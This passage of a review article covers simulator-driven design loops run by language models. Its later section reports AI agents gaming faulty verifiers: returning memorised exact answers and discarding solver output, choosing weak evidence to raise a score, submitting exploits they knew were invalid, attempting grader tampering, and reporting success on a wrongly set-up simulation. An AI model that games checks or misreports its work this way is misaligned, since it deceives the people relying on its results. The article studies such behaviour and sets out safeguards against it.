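| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 | 37 | 43 |

The two older Gemini models did much worse with more freedom. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best when it wrote its own code, but this beat the fixed workflow by only five tasks, and each task ran once. Letting models plan but not write simulation code barely helped, even with the strongest models.

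With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the fixed workflow also used fewer tokens, about 314,000 per run compared with 1.37 million for the coding agent. Across all five models, 50 of the coding agent's 115 failures came from faulty code, tool calls or files, while the fixed workflow had no such failures. However, 24 of the fixed workflow's failures were working designs that missed their target, compared with only six of the coding agent's.

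These scores aren't fully independent of the model being tested, because the language model that planned each design also wrote the script that scored it. A model that writes lenient scripts would appear to solve more tasks, so comparisons between models are less reliable than comparisons within one model. Even within one model, the script can differ from one configuration to the next.

The results for buildings also suggest that a fixed workflow protects against weak or slow models. Codex, one of the four coding agents, met the loop's limits in 83% of its answers with GLM 5.2 Fast but in only 14% with Qwen3.8-Flash. The divided loop met them in 77 to 91% of its answers across all four models. Some of this difference comes from factors other than design skill, such as running out of time. With Kimi K3, the agent Openclaw hit the 30-minute time limit in 93% of its runs.

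For a strong model, the stent loop is a reasonable compromise. Its harness fixes the design format, the simulation and the score, but the planner can write any analysis code. Today's best models are well ahead of those in the HALO test and may gain more from this freedom. The freedom reduces reliability only a little as long as the model can't change the verdict.

### Does a separate critic help?

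Some loops also split the planner's work between several language models. *PneuGen* (Zhong, Pontin and Maiolino, 2026) does this for soft robots that bend when inflated. A *designer* chooses the type of component, its arrangement, dimensions and air pressure. A *critic* studies the simulation results, explains what went wrong and recommends changes, with a confidence level for each. The designer can ignore the advice. Both roles use Claude Opus 5.5, and the simulator gives the score.

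The designer proposes three robots in each of six rounds. In one test, Zhong and colleagues removed the critic. In another, they removed the *response models*, which are fitted formulas that predict how each component bends under pressure. The table gives the average score over three runs, where 1 is best, with its standard error:

| Task | Full system | No critic | No response models |
|---|---|---|---|
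| Grasping simple shapes | 0.86 ± 0.10 | 0.79 ± 0.11 | 0.81 ± 0.13 |
| Grasping household objects | 0.84 ± 0.04 | 0.74 ± 0.07 | 0.76 ± 0.11 |
| Matching flat curves | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 0.92 ± 0.03 |
| Matching 3D curves | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 0.90 ± 0.00 | 0.92 ± 0.01 |

Scores were lower without the critic on all four tasks, but only the difference for flat curves was large compared with the variation between runs. The critic also reduced the number of simulations before the first success, by an average of two for grasping and six for matching curves.

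This is weak support for separate roles, because the critic sees detailed measurements that the designer doesn't. Removing the critic therefore also removes information and a second round of analysis. A fairer test would give a single model the same measurements and ask it to analyse them before proposing the next design.

The designer also sets every dimension and pressure itself, which a solver might do better. Given more than six times as many simulations, CMA-ES matched the full system on simple shapes, with a score of 0.88, but reached only 0.62 on household objects. Zhong and colleagues didn't test a version in which the model chooses the components and their arrangement and CMA-ES sets the dimensions.

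The structural design study gives another reason to doubt that extra roles help by themselves. Luo and colleagues tested three setups without the repair loop: a single prompt, one agent with all the tools, and five specialised agents. Each produced compliant designs in 56.8% of runs.

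## Why do loops stop improving, and does training help?

Most loops improve quickly over the first few results and then slow down. Sometimes there is little left to improve, as at the end of the stent run. In other cases much better designs exist, but the planner keeps adjusting its first idea, makes mistakes about how a design's parts fit together in space, or stops too early. Adding a second model as a supervisor helped a lot in one experiment. Training a model on simulator results also helps, though so far a few simulator calls at run time have helped more.

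### Fourteen simulators, up to twenty designs

*SCIDESIGNBENCH* (van Dijk and Vrkic, 2026) provides the broadest measurements of this slowdown, with 520 tasks on 14 simulators. A model may have to find a dosing schedule that produces certain drug levels in the blood, choose genes to switch off in a bacterium, or design a heat exchanger, an optical coating or a circuit of quantum gates. Most simulations take well under a second. The model designs from scratch in half of the tasks and modifies a given design in the other half. The easiest tasks have one target with a 30% tolerance, and the hardest have several targets with a 15% tolerance.

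After each design, the model reads the desired and achieved value for every target, the relative error, and a label for hit or miss. These are the success rates for designs from scratch, in percent, averaged over the ten fields in which all seven models took part:

| Model | One design, no feedback | Up to 5 designs | Up to 20 designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.0 | 66.5 | 69.5 |
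| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.8 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.9 | 66.5 | 71.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 57.3 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.6 | 62.5 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.5 | 43.2 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4o | 12.8 | 53.0 | 55.0 |

In Van Dijk and Vrkic's tests, feedback raises the average over the seven models from 22.5% on the first design to 59.2% with five designs and 65.7% with twenty, which is more than the rough doubling they describe. The first four extra designs add 37 points, and the next fifteen add fewer than seven. The best model also changes, from Sonnet 4.5 on the first design to Opus 4.6 after twenty.

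Twenty random designs per task did far worse than the models, so the models were not just choosing designs at random. But the experiment didn't compare these results with twenty fresh answers from the same model, so it can't show whether the models used the feedback or just made repeated informed guesses.

Solve rates differ a lot between fields. Sonnet 4.5 never solved a bacterium task on its first design, but solved 95% of them within five designs. Most models solved nearly all the heat exchanger and chemical reactor tasks within twenty. No model solved more than 50% of the alloy tasks or more than 50% of the controller tasks.

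### Is local search to blame?

Van Dijk and Vrkic call the models' refinement "pathologically local". The models make small changes to the numbers and rarely replace a failing approach. This fits the greedy search that Redko and colleagues found on hidden functions, and it is probably part of why loops stop improving. The published scores suggest two other causes.

On dosing schedules, five of the seven models solved 87 to 100% of tasks with up to five designs, but six of the seven scored exactly 50% with up to twenty. This is strange because a long run starts with the same five turns as a short one, so it shouldn't do much worse. The researchers suggest that long runs sometimes suffer because the model can't start afresh, but identical scores from six models seem more likely to come from a difference in the tasks or the scoring. Excluding the dosing tasks, the average gain from the last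 fifteen designs is about 11 points instead of 6.5, so the slowdown is still there but milder.

Some tasks begin with an existing design. With twenty turns, all seven models did worse on these than on designs from scratch, by 1 to 11 points over nine fields. The researchers conclude that starting designs often trap models near poor solutions. But on heat exchangers, every model scored exactly 40% with a starting design, against 90 to 100% without one, so something in the other 60% of those tasks apparently stopped every model, regardless of how it searched. Excluding heat exchangers, five of the seven models did slightly better with a starting design. Reactors are a better example of a trap, since four models fell from 95 to 100% without a starting design to 55 to 65% with one.

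The models in the benchmark also had to return only the design, in at most 2,048 tokens, so they had little room to analyse a result. A planner that can run its own analysis between designs, like the one for the stent, may well improve for longer.

### Attachment to the first machine

*Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines more closely what planners do after their first idea. Its test environment, BesiegeField, uses Besiege, a game in which players build machines from parts such as wheels, hinges and springs. The model writes a program that lists each part and where it attaches, and the game's physics engine runs the machine. The seven kinds of task are driving, throwing a boulder, delivering a load, jumping, lifting, flying and passing rotation through gears.

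The models had plenty of room to improve on some tasks. An experienced player's flying machines reached an average height of 256, while those of the best models reached about 31. On lifting, though, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 9.8 of 10 trials on average, almost as often as the player.

In the full workflow, one model call divides the machine into modules and others build them. An inspector then criticises the machine without running it, and a *refiner* edits it. After that, the refiner makes further edits with simulation results in hand. The table gives average scores over the valid machines, of which there were at most eight per entry:

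| | Throwing: first machine | After critique only | After simulation feedback | Driving: first machine | After critique only | After simulation feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5 | 8.2 | 15.7 | 27.9 | 17.8 | 30.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 36.2 | 26.6 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0 | 0 | 5.3 | 29.3 | 20.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.8 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 11.8 |

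Simulation feedback clearly helped with throwing. On driving, critique without simulation made three models' vehicles worse, and for Gemini and o3, the later feedback did little more than reverse that decline.

Searching for longer added little. Gemini's average throwing score rose from 15.0 after two rounds of refinement to 16.4 after ten, and its best machine did not change between rounds five and ten. Only o3 gained much from the later rounds, going from 5.3 to 8.5. How the harness chose among the edits also made little difference. Gemini averaged 14.7 when the harness kept the best of several edits each round and 15.0 when it kept a random valid one. The sample of machines is very small, but the result makes sense if all the edits are variations on one concept.

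Zhang and colleagues also watched people who were new to the task. These novices struggled too, but they switched between quick tests and large redesigns, while the models tended to keep editing their first mechanism. Dividing the work into modules can make this worse for weaker models, because in later calls they keep refining a mechanism that was wrong from the start.

Some failures came more from misplacing parts than from poor design ideas. A model would describe a workable catapult, then attach the arm to the wrong part or mount a wheel facing the wrong way. When models had to give each part's coordinates instead of naming the part it attaches to, three of five produced no valid machine in eight attempts. Without information about which attachment failed, a planner has little basis for choosing between repairing the design and trying a new concept. The problem also persisted in Codex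 5.5, a newer coding agent. It built better vehicles than Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaging 48, but much weaker catapults, averaging 5.9 even when it could view images of them.

### A supervisor for a stuck planner

*Design fixation* is a designer's early attachment to one kind of solution. In *Supervising Ralph Wiggum*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2026) tested two remedies for it on a battery pack design task. The pack had to deliver 48 A at 400 V, stay at or below 60 °C and fit in a box of 1,000 × 1,000 × 250 mm. The planner, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the positions, spacing and wiring of standard cells to maximize capacity, which had to be at least 50 Ah.

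The problem contains a trap. When a pack gets too hot, the obvious repair is to space the cells further apart, but that leaves room for fewer of them. The better repair is to add cells. About 108 cells in series give 400 V, and if $p$ such strings run in parallel, each cell carries $48/p$ amperes. With a resistance of 0.05 ohms per cell, the whole pack produces

$$108\,p \times \left(\frac{48}{p}\right)^2 \times 0.05 \approx \frac{12{,}400}{p} \text{ watts}$$

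of heat. With 20 strings that is about 620 W, and with 75 strings about 166 W. Since each string also adds 2.5 Ah, the change that cools the pack is the one that raises its capacity.

The researchers ran three versions of the loop 30 times each. In the plain loop, the planner reads the simulation results and its past designs, and stops when it is confident it can't meaningfully improve the pack. The *self-regulating* loop adds a summary of progress and an instruction for the planner to judge whether it is improving, name the main obstacle and consider alternatives. In the *co-regulating* loop, a second copy of the model reads the summary, makes that assessment and advises the planner.

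| Loop | Average capacity (Ah) | Median capacity (Ah) | Designs tried, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72 | 62.5 | 9.1 |
| Self-regulating | 106 | 100 | 9.1 |
| Co-regulating | 141 | 160 | 9.4 |

Cohen's $d$ measures effect size as the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data, and 0.8 conventionally counts as large. It was 0.96 for self-regulation over the plain loop, 1.85 for co-regulation over the plain loop, and 0.75 for co-regulation over self-regulation.

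Each run could try 30 designs, but the plain planner stopped after about nine because it wrongly treated the task as finished. Its average capacity was only 37% of the 192.5 Ah reached by the best pack in any run. None of its final packs had more than about 6,000 cells, while two thirds of the co-regulated ones did.

This is better evidence that a second model helps than the soft-robot study, where the critic saw measurements that the designer didn't. Here the self-regulating planner got the same summary and questions as the pair, and still did worse. Xu and colleagues suspect that the advice works as a fresh reminder at the end of a long prompt, but they haven't tested this. They also tried only one problem and one model. The self-regulating loop changed several things at once, including an instruction to aim for higher performance, which might be enough to stop a planner from quitting early.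 On this problem, a short program that tries every layout would probably do better than any of the three loops.

Other ways to make models try alternatives have had mixed results. Exploratory proposals helped to site base stations in one of two districts, but Redko and colleagues' instruction to search like a Bayesian optimiser changed nothing. *SCIDESIGNBENCH* doesn't settle whether restarts help. It gave each model three short runs or one long one, and the short runs did much better only in dosing.

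### How much history to read

A loop can also slow down as the record of its past attempts grows. Lei, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *MarkovSim*, describe an earlier finite-element agent that lost track of its constraints as failed attempts filled its context, and began to change model parameters arbitrarily. But dropping old results may lead the planner to repeat mistakes that are no longer in its context.

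Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, measured such choices on software, games and prompts. No setting was best everywhere:

- *Starting point.* The model improved a program that predicts outcomes from data. On one competition, the best of five runs beat 87% of human entries when the program started as several functions, and 73% when it started as one. On another competition, the single function won by 76% to 55%.
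- *Length of each record.* On eight Atari games, the model revised a game-playing program after either a single move or a longer stretch of play. Each option won on four games.
- *Batch size.* The model read one, three or five examples before each revision of a prompt. One example was best on three tasks, three examples on three others, and five on the remaining two.

When the researchers varied all three together, the results again depended on the combination. But each score came from only 15 test tasks, so many of the differences amount to one or two tasks.

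Their most practical result concerns how to divide a limited context. If the model reads $B$ attempts with $L$ steps each, the context takes up roughly

$$C \approx c_{\text{code}} + B\,(c_{\text{task}} + c_{\text{step}}\,L)$$

tokens, where $c_{\text{code}}$ is the length of the program under revision, $c_{\text{task}}$ the fixed text for each attempt and $c_{\text{step}}$ the length of one recorded step. On a set of terminal tasks, it worked well to set $L$ to about two thirds of $c_{\text{task}}/c_{\text{step}}$ and spend the rest of the context on more attempts. Nie and colleagues then applied this rule to longer programming tasks, and it came within 0.008 of the best tested setting at every context size. The fullest records were best in only two of ten comparisons.

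On the programming tasks, context size had little effect on the rule's score, which was 0.229 with 60,000 tokens and 0.267 with 480,000. Nobody has tried the rule on a physical design loop, where one row of numbers may replace a long record of steps.

*MarkovSim* uses a planner that builds finite-element models step by step. Whenever the planner moves between writing, checking and repairing a step, the harness discards the conversation and starts a new context that contains only the current step's plan, an inventory of the model so far and the location of the saved files. Those files record every attempt and why it failed, and the planner can open them when needed.

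The runs took about 500 to 1,150 model calls each, but each new context began at around 11,000 tokens and none grew beyond 55,000. Of 18 runs on six textbook problems, 16 came within 10% of the reference value. The planner could also repair earlier steps, and corrected seven of the eight faults that had reached the finished part of a model.

Bounded context clearly works as engineering, but whether it improves the designs is an open question. Lei and colleagues didn't run a version with the full history for comparison. A stronger model also stood in for the human engineer and corrected the planner 27 times. Both failed runs involved errors that the checks missed (a unit mismatch and a wrong sign), and a shorter context wouldn't have prevented either.

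### Turning a verdict into a reward

All these remedies change the context $c_k$ but leave the model's weights $\theta$ as they are. Training changes $\theta$, so that the model's first design is better.

Van Dijk and Vrkic trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in two stages. First it imitated several thousand successful designs that a random search had found. Then it practised on new goals with the simulator as judge, through a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each goal, the model writes a group of $K$ designs, the simulator tests them, and each design $k$ gets a reward $r_k$. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

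$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. It then makes designs with a positive $A_k$ more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of the first stage.

In the drug-molecule task, a design earns 1 point for each target it meets and 5 more for meeting them all. Suppose a goal has three targets, and four designs meet three, two, one and one of them. Their rewards are 8, 2, 1 and 1, with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of about 2.9. The first design gets $A = 1.7$ and the others get −0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. If all four designs were the same, every $A$ would be zero and the model would learn nothing. This happened often with groups of four, so the researchers used groups of 32.

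The table gives success rates for a single design without feedback, in percent:

| Task | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Best general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a molecule to get drug-like properties | 30 | 41 | 40 |
| Design a dosing schedule | 24 | 36 | 48 |
| Modify a dosing schedule | 32 | 47 | 52 |
| Modify a molecule to bind a protein | 42 | 59 | 62 |

These are good results for such a small model, though a little flattering. The first two scores are from the best point during training, and the dosing scores come from a different set of test tasks than the general models' scores.

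### When training pays

A trained model needs no simulator when it gets a new goal, but that is a weak advantage for the tasks in the table. A dosing simulation takes about 25 milliseconds, and four general models solved 97 to 100% of the dosing tasks when they could test up to five schedules. Even the puzzling long runs mostly reached 50%, compared with 36% for the trained model.

Training is hard when simulations are slow. Groups of 32 designs over 800 training steps require at least 25,600 simulations, which would take almost six years on one machine at two hours each, as for the stent. The dosing examples for the imitation stage took another 1.5 million simulations. Van Dijk and Vrkic argue that training still becomes more attractive as simulations get slower, because the initial simulations are spread over many later goals. But if a loop uses 20 simulations per goal, the trained model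 would have to handle 1,280 goals to save as many simulations as the reinforcement-learning stage alone used, even if it did as well as the loop. Training therefore suits a company that solves the same kind of problem thousands of times, and is a poor fit for a single unusual part.

It is also unclear how far the skill carries over to other simulators or fields. The test goals were new but came from the same simulators as the training goals, and the researchers trained a separate model for each field. Training one model to imitate examples from all 14 fields taught it the answer format but little about drug molecules.

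BesiegeField gives a reason to doubt that training cures fixation. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on 9,982 example machines, then rewarded it for how far its vehicles drove or how high and far its catapults threw. The best machine in a batch improved substantially, but the model mostly adjusted the positions and supports of a mechanism it already used, and its outputs grew less varied as the rewards rose. Rewarding a group for its best machine instead of its average worked better, because a design search needs only one good result and this reward leaves room for risky attempts.

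A trained model could also propose the first design for a loop to improve. Van Dijk and Vrkic suggest this but haven't tried it. It might remove the need for the early simulations, which bring most of the gain, but if the model has learned to favour one mechanism, the loop could also settle on that mechanism sooner.

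## What happens when the verifier is wrong or incomplete?

Running a loop and training on the verifier's results both improve whatever the verifier measures. If the measurement is wrong, the score can keep rising while the design gets no better. In several physics and engineering tasks in 2026, language models exploited faulty checks, mostly through gaps in the task and rarely by tampering with the verifier. Fixed limits, independent checks and human inspection catch many of these cases, but each misses some.

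### Four kinds of fault

The beam from the first example could pass a faulty check in several ways:

- *A requirement is missing.* The check covers deflection but not stress, so it accepts a beam that hardly bends but cracks.
- *The measure can improve by itself.* The limit is on deflection per kilogram of beam, so the planner can meet it by adding useless weight.
- *The simulator is outside its valid range.* The cube law assumes that the beam bends only a little. For a very thin beam, the formula still returns a number, but it is the wrong one.
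- *The set-up is wrong.* Someone enters the load in kilograms where the program expects newtons, so the simulated force is about a tenth of the real one.

It is easy to leave a requirement out of a verifier. In *WorldSolver* (2026), language models write physics simulations, and one task was to simulate a soft ball that hits a wall, flattens and springs back. GPT-5.6 Sol's ball hardly moved, but the simulation still scored fairly well on the physics checks, because a ball at rest breaks no conservation law and no check required an impact. In another task, an arch that lost its shape scored about the same as one that stood, although a separate score for visual appearance differed between the two.

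Tosca's run from the original stent left the simulator's valid range because its worst strain was 2.7 times the highest in the test data. A simple precaution is to report when this happens. The planner's instructions gave the highest strain in the test data, and its results table counted the elements that exceeded it, of which the planner's best design had none.

Unless warned, many models don't detect that a verifier is wrong or incomplete. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tested agents whose simulator lacked some of the relevant physics. At default settings, most of them confidently reported wrong physical properties. Even agents that diagnosed the problem failed to restrict their estimates to data the simulator could fit. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 handled the problem correctly.

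### Why optimisation finds the faults

Suppose the verifier gives a design $x$ the score

$$s(x) = t(x) + e(x),$$

where $t$ is the design's real quality and $e$ is the verifier's error. A loop that keeps the highest score favours good designs, but it also favours designs that the verifier overrates. This happens even if the planner proposes designs at random.

Starostina and colleagues saw a mild form of this in the stent study when they rebuilt four designs to measure the noise, and all four scored slightly worse than before. The originals were the best designs of their runs, so their scores were probably a little lucky. Scores scatter by about 0.0015 between rebuilds. If 14 designs were equally good, this noise would make the top scorer look better than it is by about $1.7 \times 0.0015 \approx 0.0026$ on average.

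Random errors like these stay small. A systematic error is more serious because it can give a design a high score, which leads the loop to develop that design further and makes the error grow. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour in AI systems, many of which come from a gap between what the designers wanted and what they rewarded. Its simplest example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and hides things in the wrong cabinets.

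### A percentage that a longer stent can meet

The original stent is 38.7 mm long and shortens by 1.33 mm, or 3.43%, when it expands. Suppose the limit were 3.43%. A 41 mm stent that also shortens by 1.33 mm would lose only 3.24% of its length, so it would seem to have gained some margin. It could even shorten by 1.41 mm, more than the original, and still pass.

Two early proposals did lengthen the stent, which is why the actual limit is in millimetres. Nothing suggests deliberate cheating, since length is an ordinary thing to change in a design. The best design from the clean run is 1% longer than the original but shortens by 1.20 mm, about 10% less than the original does, so it is better whether shortening is measured in millimetres or as a percentage of length.

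The limit in millimetres is one of four rules that the researchers wrote to close loopholes:

1. They fix the score, the limits and the tolerances before the first model call. If they later apply a looser tolerance, they report both readings and mark the later one.
2. A failed design uses up a simulation.
3. No limit is a percentage.
4. A gap in score smaller than the noise counts as a tie, and the researchers decide beforehand what counts as a win.

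The rules about failed designs and percentages restrict the planner. The other two mainly restrict the researchers, who could otherwise choose the tolerance or the run that makes their method look best. None of the four rules can make up for a requirement that nobody thought of, such as a limit on the force needed to crimp the stent.

The plate with a hole is simple enough that a planner could write its own solver, which would give it unlimited simulations, so the researchers added a rule against this. They scanned all 746 programs that the planners wrote and read the 13 that the scan flagged. None of those 13 solved the plate.

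### Floating solar panels

*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) gives a clear example of a search exploiting a physics simulator. A language model repeatedly rewrote a program that arranges solar panels in 3D, and a simulator traced the sun's rays to calculate how much energy each design would collect in one day. The first search found designs about four times as efficient as a flat panel. Some of the panels floated in mid-air, where light could pass beneath them, because no rule required them to be supported.

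A coding agent, working with a human expert, found the problem and wrote a new check. The check starts from the panels that touch the ground and moves from panel to panel through shared corners. If it can't reach every panel, the design gets a heavy penalty.

The next search also produced high-scoring designs, with slivers less than a millimetre across and stacks of overlapping panels. The ray tracer has limited numerical precision and missed solid surfaces when the gaps were this small, so several panels could collect the same light. Unlike the floating panels, which exploited a missing requirement, the slivers took the simulator outside its valid range.

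With these exploits closed, the best design with as much panel area as an earlier human-designed open cube collected 2.9% more energy than the cube, a much smaller gain than the first search suggested. The method also depends on someone recognising each exploit, which is easy for a floating panel but harder for a design that merely looks unusual.

### Correct answers without a solution

Linghu and Wang (2026), in *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations*, found a shortcut that lets an agent return the right answer without solving the equation. Benchmark builders often choose a solution first and derive the problem from it. For the equation $-u'' = f$, they might choose $u = \sin \pi x$, which gives $f = \pi^2 \sin \pi x$. An agent that reads $f$ can recognise $u$ and return it.

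An agent running GPT-5.2 returned the exact solution instead of a numerical one in 125 of its 1,162 passing runs on 290 tasks. In five of these runs, it ran a solver and then discarded the result. The researchers could identify all 125 because the exact solutions had errors below $10^{-14}$, far smaller than those of the numerical solutions. The shortcut also made some types of problems look easier than others, since it accounted for 63 of the 179 passes on wave equations but none of the 48 on elasticity.

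When the prompt required a numerical solution and forbade the shortcut, every passing program solved its equation. Of the 125 runs that had used the shortcut, 107 still passed under this prompt. The agent had mostly used the shortcut because it was available, not because it couldn't solve the equations.

The study also found a verifier that rejected correct work. One task stated its equation with the wrong sign. In two runs, agents solved the equation as written, returned the negative of the reference solution and failed. Ten tasks in the main benchmark had the same error.

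### Choosing the evidence

A planner can also exploit a verifier by choosing which data the verifier receives. *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator* (Oikonomou and Raonic, 2026) describes a program that checks whether a list of candidate terms can explain simulated data. The planner gives the program one of 12 permitted summaries of the data, each using 7, 13 or 25 time points. With too few points, numerical errors look like physics missing from the list, so the program wrongly rejects it.

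The scoring made this worse because a wrong rejection could outscore a correct identification. A definite verdict earned 10 points, plus up to 1 for identifying a law or up to 4 for rejecting the whole list. The list contained the right law in 1,500 of 1,800 cases, and always choosing the highest score gave the wrong verdict in exactly those cases.

Three Claude models then chose summaries under different instructions. The table shows wrong verdicts out of 180:

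| Model | Be accurate | Maximise the score | Report missing physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 174 | 179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 144 | 180 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 102 | 180 |

In separate questions, Opus named one coarse summary as the least trustworthy in 188 of 216 cases. In 175 of those 188, it chose the same summary when told to report missing physics. The model could evidently recognise weak evidence but used it anyway when the goal favoured it. These were single questions with fixed options, so a planner that can investigate further might do better.

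### How often it happens

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, gives a rough base rate for exploit attempts. Language models read all 2,912 runs, and people checked the suspicious findings by hand. They found attempted exploits in 38 runs (1.3%). Only eight of those runs earned any reward, and tampering with the grader never raised a score.

The exploit rate is much higher when a shortcut is readily available. It was 11% of passing runs on the differential equations. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found exploits in 57.1% of all runs. Agents often submitted exploits they had recognised as invalid, and reminding them about validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The prompt for the differential equations may have worked better because it forbade the specific shortcut, though the tasks and models also differed.

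### When the model sets up the simulation

In the stent loop, people wrote and checked the simulation set-up. Starostina and colleagues tested what happens when the language model has to do this too. The task was to shape a metal bar so that it strains as little as possible when pulled, without using more metal or lowering the pulling force. The best bar has the same width along its whole length, so they could tell whether each model had solved the right problem.

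Six models ran 20 sessions in total. Five of them produced a working study in 10 of their 11 sessions, and nine of those studies found the best bar. The sixth, Qwen 3.5, succeeded in only one of its nine sessions. In five others it never got the first design to run, partly because the harness did not pass on error messages properly.

In the remaining three, Qwen accepted a simulation that ran but measured the wrong thing, and reported success. One simulation had an elastic material instead of one that deforms permanently, another had a pulling force of zero, and the third had no strain at all. The same model had improved the stent crown by about 10% when the researchers supplied the set-up, so a model that can improve a design may still fail to set up the problem.

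Automatic checks can catch many such errors. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) reports that checks on AI-written simulation code reduced silent failures from 42% to 1.5% of 134 cases. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026), checking simulator input files against a list of required sections stopped agents from leaving out whole sections. But a complete file can still describe the wrong problem, and the study recommends expert review.

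### Which safeguards catch what

| Safeguard | Works well against | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limits, fixed in advance | Measures that improve by themselves | Requirements nobody wrote down |
| Held-out cases | Solutions that fit only the visible tests | Errors that the hidden cases share |
| A second, more detailed simulator | Missing physics, results outside the valid range | Assumptions that both simulators share |
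| Physical sanity checks | Impossible results, such as zero force or floating parts | Plausible wrong results |
| Human review | Missing requirements, a wrong set-up | Errors in complicated code |

All of these work only if the planner can't access the verifier's files. In Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues' *PhysDesignBench* (2026), the verifier runs in a separate container, rebuilds the submitted design and recalculates its performance. *Frontier-Eng* (2026) takes scores only from the verifier's own logs. These measures prevent tampering, but they wouldn't have stopped the floating panels, which satisfied all the rules in force.

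It also makes sense to test the verifier before using it. Momeni and colleagues test theirs on deliberately invalid designs. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), an agent tried to break 25 new robot simulations using only permitted actions, and found a real defect in about three quarters of them. In a football simulation, for example, pushing the ball into the turf launched it at high speed.

Held-out cases work best when they change the problem so that a memorised answer no longer works. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), agents wrote a solver for flow through branched channels, and all three attempts failed on hidden cases with different shapes. When Linghu and Wang reran programs with new coefficients and geometries, every program that had solved its original task also passed.

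A second simulator can catch the first one's errors only if it differs in the parts that may be wrong. The full-deployment check on the stent added physics, but the earthquake and wind checks on the buildings used the same structural model as the loop, so they would miss errors in that model. If no better simulator exists, rerunning the same one with one numerical setting changed can reveal some errors. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) uses such reruns to find tests in which a robot placed an object correctly but a simulation error then threw the object out of place.

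Requiring several checks to agree reduces errors but leaves more cases undecided. In Oikonomou and Raonic's main test, the finest summary alone gave 41 wrong verdicts and left 317 of 1,800 cases undecided. Requiring four summaries to agree cut the wrong verdicts to 3 but left 362 cases undecided. On a second benchmark, the finest summary alone was right in all 900 cases, while the agreement rule left 255 undecided. If one summary is known to be accurate, choosing it in advance may be better than requiring agreement.

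Human review is probably the best way to find a missing requirement, but it is less reliable for checking whether complicated code properly solves a problem, and running the code on changed data works better. Two experts read 90 programs whose methods were hard to follow. They agreed that 42 hadn't properly solved the equation and disagreed about 47 of the other 48. Linghu and Wang then ran the programs on changed data and found that none had returned a disguised exact solution, although 28 worked only on problems that shared some structure with the original.

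### When the verifier is another model

Some tasks have no simulator or formal check, so a language model judges the results. An ordinary judge gives each attempt a whole-number score, which caused ties in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, instead average over all the scores that the model considered:

$$R = \frac{1}{CK}\sum_{c,\,k} \bar g_{ck}, \qquad \bar g_{ck} = \sum_g g\,p_{ck}(g).$$

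Here $p_{ck}(g)$ is the probability that the model gives the attempt a score of $g$ on criterion $c$ in its $k$-th reading, and $\bar g_{ck}$ is the average score for that criterion and reading. $R$ is the mean of these averages over $C$ criteria and $K$ repeated readings. Suppose the model gives one attempt a 60% chance of 15 points and a 40% chance of 16, and another a 60% chance of 15 and a 40% chance of 12. An ordinary judge gives both attempts 15, but their average scores are 15.4 and 13.8.

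With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, this raised the share of pairs in which the successful attempt scored higher from 73.1% to 77.5%. Combining three criteria raised it to 78.3%, which is accurate enough to be useful for choosing among attempts. The method solved 86.5% of Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 98.9% for a perfect verifier choosing from every attempt on the leaderboard.

The judge isn't a sound verifier, though, because it preferred a failed attempt to a successful one in more than a fifth of pairs. It also only ranks attempts, so it still ranks one first when all of them fail. Going from one reading to 16 raised accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.4%. If each reading were right 75% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority of 15 readings would be right about 98% of the time. Most of the errors must therefore recur from one reading to the next, and a loop that optimises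 against the judge could learn to exploit them.

Measuring tools make a model's verdict easier to check, but not necessarily more accurate. *VeriPhy* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checks AI-generated videos for physical errors. Before seeing a video, a language model turns the video's description into claims, such as that a ball bounces off a wall, and plans how to test them. Other programs then track objects, estimate depth and detect sounds. Fixed rules label each claim as supported, contradicted or unknown.

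VeriPhy found 228 of the 304 flaws that people had marked in 149 videos. An earlier method that asks a model one yes/no question per claim found 164, but a single prompt to the same model found 222. These figures leave out false alarms, and a system that flagged everything would find all 304. The researchers used these videos during development, so results on new ones could be worse.

VeriPhy missed a quarter of the flaws, and many of its tools are trained models that also make mistakes. Its main advantage is that a person can trace each verdict to a measurement and a moment in the video. It can also return "unknown", so a harness can send doubtful cases to a simulator or a person.

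## What changes when the verifier is a real experiment?

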